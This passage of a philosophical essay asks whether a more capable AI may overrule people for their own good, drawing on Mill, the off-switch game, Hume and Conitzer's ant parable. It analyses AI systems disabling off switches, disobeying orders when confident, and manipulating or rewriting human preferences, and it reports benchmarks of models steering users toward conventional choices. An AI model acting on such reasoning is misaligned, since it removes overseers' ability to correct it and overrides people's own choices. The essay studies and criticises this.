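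The vaccination example therefore can't show that a more intelligent agent would treat our interests as trivial, because the parent takes the child's interests very seriously. It shows only that such an agent may disregard the weaker party's opinion of those interests. The comparison is reassuring only if a superintelligence would care about us as the parent cares about the child, as well as knowing more than we do. If the orthogonality thesis is true, greater knowledge doesn't guarantee that concern.

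### What entitles the parent to decide

Knowledge and concern together aren't enough to justify overriding a child. A neighbour who is an immunologist and loves the child as much as her parents do still can't take her to be vaccinated without asking them. Several other facts support the parents' decision, and any of them might not be true of a superintelligence.

Part of what justifies a parent in having a child vaccinated against her will is that the child benefits. Her classmates also benefit, because she is less likely to infect them, but the parent would have a good reason without them. If doctors wanted the child's bone marrow to save a stranger, the parent couldn't justify the procedure in the same way, however much good it did. A superintelligence might restrict people alive today for the benefit of future generations or other machines. Whether or not that was right, it would be putting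 other interests ahead of those people's interests rather than serving them. The phrase "humanity's own good" hides this, because the people who are harmed may not be the people who benefit.

What counts as a benefit also changes as a person grows up. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, argue that an AI system assists someone only if it helps her advance the plans and projects that matter to her and respects her basic entitlements. A baby has no such plans, so her parents can decide most of what is good for her by thinking about her health. Adults do have plans, so a superintelligence couldn't always tell from medicine alone whether an operation would benefit them. An operation that relieves knee pain but rules out climbing may be bad for a climber and good for his brother, who has the same knee problem but prefers chess.

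The harm of a vaccination is small, and doctors know roughly how bad it can get. A minority of children get a fever or a sore arm, and about one dose in a million causes a severe allergic reaction. A superintelligence could limit itself to harms of this size, but the argument doesn't require it to. Someone could use the same five steps to defend reorganizing the economy against everyone's wishes, even though that, unlike a vaccine, hasn't been tested on a few thousand volunteers first.

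Other adults can also check the parent's evidence. Researchers have compared vaccinated and unvaccinated children for decades, and anyone can ask a doctor unconnected with the family. A superintelligence far above every human might have no independent equals. People could still check some of its claims, because testing a cure takes less insight than inventing one. But they couldn't test a claim that a century of restrictions would be worthwhile in the end. Other AI systems might check it for them, but people would need grounds to trust those systems, which might have picked up the same mistakes from similar training.

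Parents are accountable too. A court can order a blood transfusion that the parents refuse, and the authorities can take a child away from parents who abuse her. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper about designing AI to support human flourishing, asks to whom anyone would be accountable if such systems failed or disadvantaged certain groups. It also asks who has the standing to define flourishing, and lists individuals, communities, AI companies and democratic institutions as candidates. Somebody answers for a system's mistakes only as long as people can shut it down or sue its makers, and they could do neither if it became too powerful.

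#### Later consent

The child will also be able to judge her parents' decision when she grows up. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin made this central to his account of parental authority in *Paternalism* (1972), which describes parents' restrictions as a wager that the child will later recognize that they were wise. Parents who vaccinate usually win this wager, since most adults are glad they never had measles.

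An intervention can create the approval that is supposed to justify it. A cult that takes in a fifteen-year-old may make her grateful to it by the time she is thirty. Her gratitude doesn't justify what the cult did, because the cult produced it. A measles vaccine doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't affect the child's later opinion of vaccines. But a superintelligence that could persuade nearly anyone of nearly anything could get later consent for whatever it had done.

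The philosophers Price and Vold, whose Cambridge essay raised the prospect of "ethical overlords", worry that such machines might restrict us so skilfully that "we don't notice the fences". They ask whether we want to live in "a well-curated moral zoo". They also accept that losing a freedom can be progress, as with the freedoms to keep slaves, put children to work in factories and smoke in restaurants. But these bans mainly protect people other than those they restrict, so they do little to support overruling someone for his own good.

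By twenty, the child may understand vaccines as well as her parents did, and in most countries their authority over her has already ended. But people wouldn't catch up with a superintelligence just by waiting. It would have to teach or enhance them, and it might also have to decide when they were ready to judge it.

### Mill's exceptions

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) is the classic argument against paternalism towards adults. Mill held that society may use force against one of its members only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's own good is not a sufficient reason. But he allowed for ignorance. If a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. If there is time to warn him and the bridge is merely risky, the decision is his.

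A superintelligence could treat us as Mill's bystander treats the man at the bridge, stopping us only long enough to explain the danger and then letting us choose. This would work in many cases where it knew something we didn't, but not for choices we couldn't understand at all.

Mill denied this protection to children and to what he called "backward states of society", in which he thought the people as a whole were still in their "nonage", or childhood. He wrote that despotism was a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if it aimed at their improvement and achieved it. This was a practical question for Mill, who had worked for thirty-five years for the East India Company, which governed much of India, and had retired only the year before the book appeared.

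The Company lacked nearly everything that supports the parent's decision. The British decided that Indians were like children, what would count as improvement, and whether it had happened. They also took revenue from the people they claimed to be helping. Indians couldn't dismiss the Company, and their supposed childhood had no set end. Mill required that the despotism actually improve people, but this was little protection while the rulers judged whether they had met the condition. Mill was one of the most intelligent defenders of liberty in his century, and the comparison with childhood still led him to defend the Company's rule.

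Mill's test for who counts as a child is more useful than his application of it. He excluded people who could not yet be "improved by free and equal discussion". Like Buchanan's threshold for moral status, the test sets a fixed standard. An adult who can consider reasons and act on them meets it, even if other people are more intelligent. So a physics professor has no right to choose a bricklayer's holidays for him, even if she would choose better.

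The vaccination argument instead makes childhood depend on the capability gap, so that anyone far enough below another mind counts as a child in relation to it. A defender can say that the gap between the professor and the bricklayer is too small, and that a large enough one would matter. That may be true, but the toddler at the clinic is no evidence for it. She is far less capable than her parents and also can't follow a discussion of measles, so we can't tell from her case which of these facts gives her parents the right to decide.

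### The off-switch game

Even if a superintelligence had no right to overrule us, a system that cared about us might do it anyway. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot whose only goal is to do what is best for a human, although it isn't sure what that is. The robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch; switch itself off, which is worth zero; or tell the human its plan and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

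If the human always decides correctly, waiting for her decision is never worse for the robot than its other options, even if the robot is almost certain that the action is good. She will let it act only if the action is good for her, and will otherwise press the switch to prevent the harm. The robot can therefore infer from her pressing the switch that the action was bad, which it couldn't infer if a bolt of lightning had stopped it.

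Real people make mistakes, and a simple example shows how much difference these make. Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. If the robot acts without asking, the expected value is

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

Now suppose it asks a human who makes the wrong decision at a rate e, whether the action is good or bad. She allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so asking is worth

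0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e

Asking is worth 8 − 12e, where e is the probability that the human is wrong, and acting unasked is worth 4. Asking is therefore better only if she is wrong less than a third of the time. If she decided by tossing a coin, she would be wrong half the time, and asking her would be worth only 2.

If the robot becomes surer, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, acting without asking is worth 9.7 and asking is worth 9.9 − 10.1e. Asking is then better only if the human is wrong less than about 2% of the time.

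| Human's error rate | Value of asking if the robot is 80% sure | Value of asking if it is 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.00 | 9.90 |
| 1% | 7.88 | 9.80 |
| 10% | 6.80 | 8.89 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 4.85 |
| Value of acting unasked | 4.00 | 9.70 |

The surer robot would overrule a human who is right nine times out of ten, and the less sure robot would ask her. Both want only what is good for her, so both give her interests full weight. If greater intelligence makes an agent surer of its judgements, it can therefore lead the agent to defer less while caring just as much. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a case similar to the vaccination, in which a self-driving car takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is quite sure what it should do, and the toddler is very likely to misuse a big red off switch, so it would be irresponsible for the car to offer one.

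The size of the possible harm matters as much as the robot's confidence. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that the action is worth +10 to the human, but the action is worth -500 instead of -20 if the robot is wrong. Acting without asking is now worth 4.9, and asking is better if the human errs less than about 34% of the time. A parent can safely be a little overconfident about a vaccination because a mistake would do little harm. A superintelligence that was just as sure about rebuilding the economy would have far more reason to ask.

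Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked out the effect of human error when people rarely choose wrongly on high-stakes decisions and the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

#### Learning to disobey

In the off-switch game, the robot decides only once. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a robot that receives a series of orders and uses them to estimate what the human wants. It can carry out each order or do something else. They prove that if the human sometimes gives the wrong order, a robot that makes the best use of what it has learned does better than one that always obeys.

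The robot can gain this advantage only by disobeying. As it learns more about what the human wants, it obeys less often, until it follows only the orders that are best for her. The worse her decisions, the more it eventually gains by ignoring them, although her confusing orders also slow its learning. Milli and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow but shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

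Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe "the darker side" of this result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. A robot that served an irrational human's preferences as well as possible would take control away from her, because it could get her more of what she wants by making her behave like a perfectly rational version of herself than by leaving her alone. Manipulative advertising is a mild way of changing how people behave, and they also mention propaganda, drugs and coercive brain surgery.

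They show that even a perfectly rational human might not be safe if the robot could change what she wants. Suppose that leaving her alone is worth 100 by her present preferences. Giving her new preferences that are very easy to satisfy would be worth 98 by her old preferences and 1,000 by the new ones. If the robot thinks there is even a 1% chance that the new preferences are the ones that count, changing her is worth 0.99 × 98 + 0.01 × 1,000, or about 107, so it changes her. She would probably approve afterwards, as the grateful cult member does.

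### When the surer agent is wrong

In these models, a caring robot has good reason to overrule people if its confidence is justified. Suppose instead that the robot believes its action has a 99% chance of being good when the true chance is 80%. The possible harm is again 20, and the human errs 10% of the time. The robot expects 9.7 from acting unasked and 8.89 from asking, so it acts. In fact, acting is worth 4 and asking 6.8, so the robot's attempt to help leaves the person worse off on average than if it had asked. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn designers that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct, while an underconfident one will be ineffective.

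The human's objections may do little to correct such a robot. If it is 99% sure that its actions are good and knows that she errs 10% of the time, it will conclude that eleven out of twelve of her refusals are mistakes. But if only 80% of its actions are actually good, nine out of thirteen of her refusals are correct. The robot attributes her resistance to confusion, as a parent does with a child's tears. It would discover its mistake only if it could see the results, and some harms are permanent by the time anyone sees them.

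Milli and colleagues found a common way for this to happen. In their simulations, a robot estimated how much a human cared about each of several features of its actions. When its model left out some of the features she cared about, the robot obeyed too little and could do worse than one that always obeyed. When its model included extra features she didn't care about, it obeyed more than it needed to, but still did better than a robot that always obeyed. Suppose a medical system considers only how long patients live and how much pain they feel. If a woman refuses a treatment because it would leave her too drowsy to talk to her family, the system will classify her refusal as a mistake.

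They suggest a way for the robot to notice the problem. It obeys its first ten orders and checks whether its model can explain each one as a sensible choice for a person with some set of preferences. If too many orders make no sense, it concludes that its model is missing something and continues to obey. In the simulations, this helped the robot when features were missing and did little harm otherwise. The medical system could likewise suspect its model if sensible patients kept making choices that it couldn't explain. The check wouldn't detect a model that explained every choice but explained some of them wrongly.

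A more intelligent system would be less likely to overlook the family's importance to the patient. But Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even a system that could predict everything a person would ever do couldn't work out what that person wants from behaviour alone. If a man smokes, the same behaviour could come from wanting to smoke and choosing well, wanting to stop and choosing badly, or even wanting the opposite of everything he does and always choosing the worst option available.

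Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system can't work out what the man wants by choosing the simplest theory of his behavior, because the absurd theory, in which he always does the opposite of what he wants, is about as simple as the sensible one. The system needs some assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and it can't get them by watching people. Humans share many such assumptions, which is why nearly everyone agrees that a toddler who fights off a vaccination is making a mistake. They agree much less about an adult who refuses chemotherapy or gives away her savings, so a superintelligence that overruled her would be relying on one disputed view of what a good decision is.

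### Valuing choice for its own sake

A caring agent that was right every time might still wrong people by overruling them. In the off-switch game, the human gets +10 from a good action whether she allowed it or the robot disabled the switch. Many people would say she has lost something if the robot disabled the switch.

Mill had two reasons for letting adults choose for themselves. The first was that a person usually knows his own circumstances and feelings better than anyone else does, though a superintelligence might know them as well or better. The second was that a person's own way of living is best for him because it is his own, even if another way would be better in itself. A superintelligence's greater knowledge doesn't affect the second reason.

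Armstrong and Mindermann admit in a footnote that their mathematics doesn't yet include ideas such as "mental integrity" and "self-determination". It also has no natural baseline for measuring interference, so a robot that fails to make someone perfectly rational counts as overriding her preferences, just as one that drugs her does. Most people see a large moral difference between the two cases.

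The calculation could also count the loss of choice. If being overruled harms the human by 2 units, whatever the result, the robot that is 80% sure should now ask her as long as she errs less than half the time, instead of less than a third. For the robot that is 99% sure, the limit on her error rate rises from about 2% to about 22%, so it would now ask the woman who is right nine times out of ten. But counting the loss of choice would protect her only when the stakes are small. If the action's possible benefit and harm were both a hundred times larger, and the harm of being overruled were still 2, the limit would fall back to about 2%.

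London and Heidari object to putting every part of a person's life on one scale. They note that on certain Kantian views, respecting people means refusing to treat some of their interests as tradeable. Amodei similarly states that society should never sacrifice self-determination for efficiency. An agent that followed a rule of deference would ask even when it expected to do better by acting alone. By asking the human who errs 10% of the time, the robot that is 99% sure would give up 0.81 units per action, about 8% of the value it expected. People who care about governing themselves might consider this loss acceptable, and deference would also protect them if the robot was less reliable than it thought.

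Hardly anyone would apply such a rule to the toddler in the self-driving car, so the rule needs a standard for who qualifies. Under Mill's fixed test, nearly all adults would qualify, however intelligent the machine became.

Letting people choose doesn't guarantee that they will do well. *Position* (2026), which argues for language models that promote users' well-being, objects to assistants that treat respect for autonomy as simply doing what the user asks. It cites research linking self-focused attention with depression and anxiety, and attention to others with greater well-being. But it also warns that heavy-handed guidance can make people resist, and says an assistant has to guide users without becoming paternalistic. A friend can do this by giving frank advice and then accepting the other person's decision.

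### Tests of paternalism in language models

Some researchers now write this kind of respect into the instructions they use to train models. Under the specification in *SIGMA* (2026), a model should respect users' autonomy and regard them as "intelligent adults" who can judge their own good, since they bear the results of their choices. The model should give honest assessments even when they are unwelcome, but shouldn't lecture or moralize. It isn't required to help with genuinely harmful conduct. The model would treat users much as Mill's bystander treats the man at the risky bridge.

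Writing such an instruction doesn't ensure that models follow it. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested how 25 models supported users' control over their own lives. A separate language model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users for each kind of behaviour, and another scored the answers. In one test, the user had to give up something conventionally valued for a strange priority, as a palindrome lover might turn down money for the sake of a palindrome. A model scored well if it accepted this priority and helped the user act on it, and badly if it steered the user towards the money.

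The average score was 42%. Meta's models averaged 56%, xAI's 52% and Anthropic's 25%. The models could only give advice, so their steering was gentler than a vaccination, but the tests do show models favouring conventional benefits over what the user said mattered. Sturgeon and colleagues chose unusual values partly to avoid triggering the models' safety training, so the result may not apply to more familiar disagreements, such as those about religion or risky sports.

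In another test, the user asked the model to make an important life decision and promised to act on the answer. Anthropic's models did best, averaging 60%, and xAI's did worst, with 18%. Most models expressed some hesitation but still recommended a course of action. A model can therefore be reluctant to take decisions away from people and still push them towards conventional choices. One could also argue that a model is being paternalistic if it refuses to decide when the user has asked it to.

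Sturgeon and colleagues found no consistent relationship between how capable a model is and how much it supports users' control. In a preregistered check, 468 people rated 900 of the models' answers. The raters often disagreed with one another, but the model used to score the answers agreed with their average rating more than individual raters agreed with the average of the others.

Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026), in *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, report that models have become less respectful of autonomy. They gave 27 models and 1,649 American adults the same ten dilemmas, each of which set two of five values (safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity) against each other. About 19% of the people put autonomy first overall, but none of the 23 models that answered consistently enough to be compared did.

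Mitic and colleagues also compared older and newer versions of models from six companies. The weight the models gave autonomy fell in five of the six families, a trend that would be unlikely if the order of the versions didn't matter (p = 0.013). In two dilemmas they classed as low-stakes, about quitting a job and writing satire, the share of choices favouring autonomy fell by an average of 22 percentage points between the oldest and newest versions. People favoured autonomy in 54% of low-stakes choices and 46% of high-stakes ones.

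This trend doesn't establish that capability makes models more paternalistic. Newer models are usually more capable, but companies also change their training from one version to the next, and xAI's Grok moved towards autonomy. DeepSeek's models, whose share fell from 67% to 3%, account for nearly half of the low-stakes decline. Without them, the average decline is 14 points. In the high-stakes dilemmas, the average hardly changed because a fall from 35% to zero in Google's Gemini roughly cancelled a rise from zero to 41% in Grok.

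A model's choice between two written options may also be a poor guide to what it does in conversation. In early tests by Sturgeon and colleagues, models' multiple-choice answers were inconsistent with what they wrote when they could answer freely. *The Pushback Paradox* (2026) introduces a more direct measure, which records how far a single user instruction moves a model away from the action it would otherwise prefer. The paper covers twelve models from six providers.

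The dilemmas Mitic and colleagues used are also much milder than anything in the vaccination argument. In one, a user with little savings asks for help with a resignation letter after a bad day at work. Writing the letter at once counts in favour of autonomy. The other option is to discuss the user's savings, the job market and health insurance first, and then write whatever letter the user decides on.

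## Interests that the weaker party cannot judge or express

Someone who asks an AI system for help with a resignation letter knows what it means to quit a job. If the system steers her away from quitting, she can complain, and other people can judge who was right. But a superintelligence might have some options that nobody could explain to her, so it would learn little from her consent or refusal. This would be true even if the system cared about her and wanted only to do what she wished.

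In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* (2025), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer points out that people can't give a direct example of an option they can't conceive of. He therefore imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve them, and he writes short memoirs by those humans. The humans count as "aligned" if they do what the ants want, as the ants themselves understand it, rather than what a biologist thinks is good for the colony. Conitzer assumes that each kind of alignment is technically possible and asks only whether the ants should be pleased with it.

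### Humans who work for ants

In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for their colony and rush to spear any anteater that comes near, jobs that make sense to an ant. Then ants start dying in large numbers. The humans have never studied disease, because their work never required it, so they keep building bridges while the colonies collapse. They do their tasks well, but a little science might have prevented deaths that their work did not.

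The ants might do better to give the humans a goal and let them choose how to achieve it. In the next memoir, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters near ant colonies. They breed anteaters on farms that cover much of the land, drop them beside the colonies and spear them. Sometimes an anteater eats many ants first, which saddens the humans, but this arrangement gives them the most satisfaction on average. The story resembles the paperclip maximizer, except that people can see in advance what is wrong with telling a machine to make paperclips. The ants could not have foreseen the farms, and nobody could explain the farms to them afterwards. Conitzer suggests that people might likewise never find out what a superintelligence had done to them.

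Another memoir describes a safer arrangement, in which humans may study whatever they like but may take only actions that an ant could recognize. When a fungus strikes, they identify it, lead infected ants away from the colony and keep the others from following. They are not allowed to develop an antifungal, because it is too far beyond anything ants understand, and many colonies collapse. Humans who are allowed only to give the ants information do no better. They can tell the ants where to find food, but they can't explain infectious disease.

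The rule against incomprehensible actions prevents both anteater farms and antifungals. The ants can't make an exception for medicine, because they would need to understand the humans' plans to know which ones were medicine. Suppose nine out of ten incomprehensible plans would each save one colony. The ants are better off with the rule if the tenth plan would destroy twenty colonies, and without it if the tenth would destroy only five, but they can't find out which is true. Conitzer adds that the rule might not keep the ants safe, since the humans could use only permitted actions to lead them towards wild anteaters and then enjoy the rescue.

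In the story about the antifungal, the humans know it is good for the ants not to die of a fungus, but the ants cannot judge the cure. The humans could overrule them, as a parent overrules a child at the clinic. The ants would then depend entirely on the humans' judgement and goodwill.

### The council

Some interests are harder for the humans to identify. In one memoir, the humans protect the ants from new diseases, meteorites and volcanic eruptions, and fill Mars with laboratories to do so. But they treat the anthill as sacred, so they are not allowed to change its structure or take ants into space. Conitzer accepts that some readers would be satisfied with this, but he wonders whether the ants might have liked to spread to other planets, even if they needed slightly different anthills there.

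In the final memoir, humans have set up a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences, which tries to work out what ants would want if they understood everything humans understand. The Council gave up asking the ants long ago, and instead interprets their behaviour and the little they can communicate. After some controversy, it decided that ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, because time would pass more slowly for them and they could watch other colonies develop rapidly. The Council has since moved on to quantum physics, and engineers are building the spaceships.

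*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists the difficulty of inferring people's preferences from their behaviour as a known obstacle to aligning AI with what they want. A smoker's behaviour may not reveal whether he wants to smoke, for example, but he presumably has some attitude to smoking. The Council faces a worse problem, because an ant has no attitude to relativity for even a perfect observer to discover.

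The Council therefore has to imagine an ant that understands relativity. Conitzer doubts that it is meaningful to ask what this ant would want, since an ant would have to be a different creature to understand the question. An ant with a physicist's knowledge and an ordinary ant's attachment to its colony may prefer to stay at home, but one that also has a physicist's curiosity may want to go. Nothing about real ants determines which of these the Council should imagine.

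The Council could instead try to maximize the ants' pleasure minus their pain. This might give it a clear answer, assuming that ants feel anything. But as Conitzer points out, this policy would depend more on the Council's conclusions about what is good for ants than on the ants' own concepts and desires, even though the Council set out to do what the ants wanted. That might turn out well, especially if there are moral truths that humans are better able to discover, but the ants would no longer have any say.

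### Are people in the ants' position?

Conitzer doesn't claim that AI will be as far above people as people are above ants. He suspects that many researchers who work on aligning superintelligence have a more modest system in mind, and he considers what that system might be.

Human intelligence may be close to an upper limit. An AI could then be better than everyone at everything, yet understand each subject only about as well as a very talented person could after a lifetime of study. People could follow its explanations if they worked hard enough, so an equivalent of the antifungal would be difficult but not impossible to explain. Conitzer finds it implausible that human intelligence is already near a limit, given how recently humans appeared.

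He thinks an AI is more likely to be vastly superior in only some abilities. For example, it might quickly design and release an organism that killed everyone, even if it couldn't invent a new scientific theory or keep itself running for a year. People would need a way to prevent this, but they wouldn't need new concepts to know they were against it.

An AI might also surpass people intellectually in every way but have no access to what human experience is like. Conitzer compares it to the colour scientist in a well-known thought experiment, who knows all about the physics of colour but has never seen red because she has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Such an AI might know everything about a grieving person's brain without knowing what grief is like. People would then know something the AI didn't, so a caring AI would have good reason to keep learning from them. But people still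 couldn't tell it how they would feel about an option they didn't understand.

#### What language changes

People, unlike ants, have language, which lets them state general principles. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines a hunter-gatherer named Fred who has never heard of AI and doesn't know what a paperclip or a solar system is. Fred still wouldn't want anyone to build an AI that covered the solar system with paperclips. Presumably he wants his family to live, and that wish rules out the paperclips. An ant that could talk might similarly forbid humans to feed ants to predators for fun, without knowing what a farm is.

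General principles work less well for the spaceships. "Don't let anything eat us" implies nothing about whether to travel near the speed of light. A principle helps with an unfamiliar option if the option affects something people already care about and the AI can recognize that it does.

People can also learn, especially with help. Five hundred years ago nobody could have explained how an antifungal works, and now a school pupil can understand the basic idea. Conitzer finds this reply more plausible than the claim that intelligence has almost reached its limit. But he says it removes the problem only if humans can eventually understand everything important, and he doesn't see how anyone could be confident of that. Quantum physics is about a century old, he says, and people have still made little progress towards a good intuitive understanding of it.

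The quantum example is less worrying than it sounds. Few people who have a brain scan understand the quantum physics behind the scanner, but they can decide sensibly whether to have one because they know what it might reveal and what the risks are. To judge an option, people usually need to understand how it would affect the things they care about, but often don't need to understand how it works. They do need someone to describe the effects truthfully. This approach fails if they cannot understand the effects, for example if an option would give them a new kind of experience or change what they care about.

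### Coherent extrapolated volition

In the same 2004 essay, Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should begin by attempting something like the Council's task on behalf of all humanity. In his first example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instructions without helping him. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's "volition" is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

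Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. "Extrapolated" means the AI works out what these improved people would want. "Coherent" means it acts on their wishes where they strongly agree.

Yudkowsky knew that this could take an AI far from people's actual wishes. He uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as he is now. Fred would accept box B as soon as someone opened it. He might need years of education to accept some other wishes, and he would not understand the most distant ones.

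To deal with this, Yudkowsky suggested that distant wishes should have more power to stop things than to start them. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our far wiser selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons that no one alive can grasp. The AI shouldn't encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. If people's extrapolated wishes were too chaotic to predict, the AI should ask a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

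An AI with these rules would be more careful than Conitzer's Council, which builds spaceships because ants would probably like them. The AI might also allow the antifungal, because even though an ant can't understand the medicine, a wish for a healthy colony is close to what it already wants. However, Yudkowsky called the essay obsolete when he published it, and he was no longer sure that the rules about influence belonged in the AI's initial design.

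The main objection is that the answer may depend on how the AI extrapolates. For example, it could model a woman who grew up in a strict religious community as she would be after ten years of studying science and history, or after ten years of prayer and study with the wisest members of her faith. Both versions of her would know more than she does and would have thought more carefully, but one might have left the religion and the other might have become more devout. If the AI asked them which process was better, each might well recommend her own, and the real woman may have no opinion about which of them speaks for her.

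In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises three problems, including indeterminacy, for the view that what you should value depends on what an idealized version of you would value. He concludes that people can't forever aim to approximate the self they would become in ideal conditions, and have to create themselves. *Positive Alignment* doesn't assume that human flourishing leads to a single coherent endpoint, and *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) describes as unhelpful the idea that humanity has a hidden goal that AI must discover.

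Yudkowsky partly anticipated this. He wanted the AI to leave options open where the extrapolation diverges, and he acknowledged that different starting methods might settle on different final answers. But the method can also affect how much disagreement the AI finds. The AI may find more agreement if it imagines people talking together for a thousand years than if it imagines them reflecting alone. Whoever chooses the method therefore decides part of the result, much as the Council does when it chooses which ant to imagine.

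*Position* would avoid some of this dependence by fixing a few requirements in advance, including honesty, because they help almost any set of goals succeed. An AI that followed extrapolated wishes might deceive people out of kindness if it concluded that an idealized humanity would approve, which a fixed requirement of honesty would rule out. People would still have to decide about the options the AI described, and they might be unable to understand some of its descriptions, even honest ones.

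### Less weight or less knowledge?

A wider gap in intelligence can make some interests harder to identify, but nothing in these stories implies that it makes them count for less. The Council employs people full-time to work out what ants would want, which nobody would do if ants had no weight. Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli, in *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which includes Conitzer's chapter, describe the challenge as a "deep epistemic mismatch" in what each side can know and understand. In the weighing rule, this mismatch affects the estimate of harm, h, but not the weight, w.

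An agent that underestimates a harm can look, to an observer, like one that gives little weight to the people harmed. Suppose a system gives people's interests a weight of 1, equal to its own, and expects no penalty for harming them. A plan would gain it 20 units and harm people by 50, but the system estimates the harm as 5 because it has missed something they couldn't express, so it goes ahead. An observer who knew the true harm and assumed that the system knew it too would conclude that it gave people's interests a weight below 0.4.

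The system could also make the opposite mistake and deprive people of something they would have loved, as the humans may do to the ants by treating the anthill as sacred. Or it might count only what it can measure, like the medical system that considered only lifespan and pain. A more careful system would treat what it couldn't measure as unknown and avoid changes it couldn't reverse.

Other interests become easier for the more intelligent agent to identify as the gap in intelligence widens. Humans know far more than ants do about which fungi kill ants, and a superintelligence should be better than any doctor at noticing that something in the water is making people ill. It would hardly need to consult people to learn that they want to stay alive, but it would have the most trouble with options that people have not yet formed wishes about.

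## When the weaker party has nothing to bargain with

A landlord may repair a boiler because he cares whether his tenant is cold, or because she could withhold the rent and take him to court. The trouble she could cause him is the penalty p in the weighing rule. If she could no longer cause any, only a landlord who cares about her would repair the boiler. Many people fear that a superintelligence would likewise have nothing to lose by harming anyone.

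The penalty depends more directly on power than on intelligence. Greater intelligence lowers p only if the stronger agent can use it to escape retaliation or to do without the weaker party's help.

### Hume's weaker creatures

In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagines rational creatures who live among people but are so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment, whatever we did to them. Hume thinks "the laws of humanity" would require us to treat them gently, but we wouldn't owe them justice, and they would keep their possessions only as long as we allowed it.

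Hume uses "justice" mainly to mean rules about property and promises, and he thinks people owe each other justice only because these rules are useful. He argues for this by describing situations where the rules would be useless. Nobody claims to own the air, because there is enough for everyone. People who cared about their neighbours as much as themselves wouldn't need fences. After a shipwreck, a survivor may grab whatever floats without asking whose it was.

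The rules are useless with the weak creatures for a different reason. A farmer benefits from leaving his neighbour's sheep alone if the neighbour does the same for him. But if the neighbour could never steal a sheep, or do anything about losing one, the farmer gains nothing by holding back. *Hume on Resentment* reads the passage in a similar way, taking true society to consist of rough equals, whose interests help to determine its conventions. The weak creatures would live under conventions that took no account of their interests.

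But a rule against robbing the creatures would be very useful to them. Hume says justice gets its merit from its usefulness to the public, so he can call this rule useless only if the creatures aren't part of the public. He excludes them because they can't defend themselves, and it isn't obvious why that should matter to a theory based on public benefit.

Critics also object that Hume denies justice to those who need it most. Suppose a baby inherits a house but has an illness that will kill her before she can speak. Her guardian sells the house and keeps the money. Most people would call this unjust as well as unkind, even though the baby could never have repaid him or taken revenge. Allen Buchanan, who defended the threshold view of moral status, argued in *Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice* (1990) that people's basic rights don't depend on what they can contribute.

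Hume's defenders reply that humanity, meaning kindness, protects the weak where justice doesn't. Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, finds this protection insufficient. In Hume's account, people can sympathize with anyone who suffers, but they mostly act to help those close to them, and it isn't a vice to do only that. Kindness to strangers is admirable, but strangers have no right to demand it, as victims of injustice have a right to demand protection.

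Hume's own examples support her. He writes that Europeans' superiority over American Indians tempted them to imagine that they were to Indians as people are to animals, and that they then threw off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". So the gentle treatment he expected didn't follow. He also says that men in many nations unite to deny women property, but he thinks women can usually break up this alliance with their charm and social skill. The weaker party therefore had some leverage in the example that turns out better.

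The dispute about justice is over what the strong owe the weak. Hume could be wrong about that and still be right that only kindness would restrain the strong, so a superintelligence might take our land even if it owed us justice.

### Could people trade with a superintelligence?

Hume thought that people extend justice to other societies as they discover that dealing with them is useful. AI optimists sometimes say that a superintelligence would likewise trade with us. A common reply is that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, thinks people who give this reply are mistaken about why we don't.

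Ants could do many jobs that people would pay for. They could clean the insides of pipes, chase insects off crops, carry glue to a crack in a wall or check a building's foundations for rot. They would also be worth paying to stay out of the kitchen. Grace estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar, and guesses that $5 a day might draw them away from foraging. A colony of meat ants can strip roughly 70 grams a day from a carcass, and she thinks a small cafeteria drops less than that in crumbs. If so, ants could clean its floor for $5 a day, while light cleaning by a person costs about $35 an hour in the United States.

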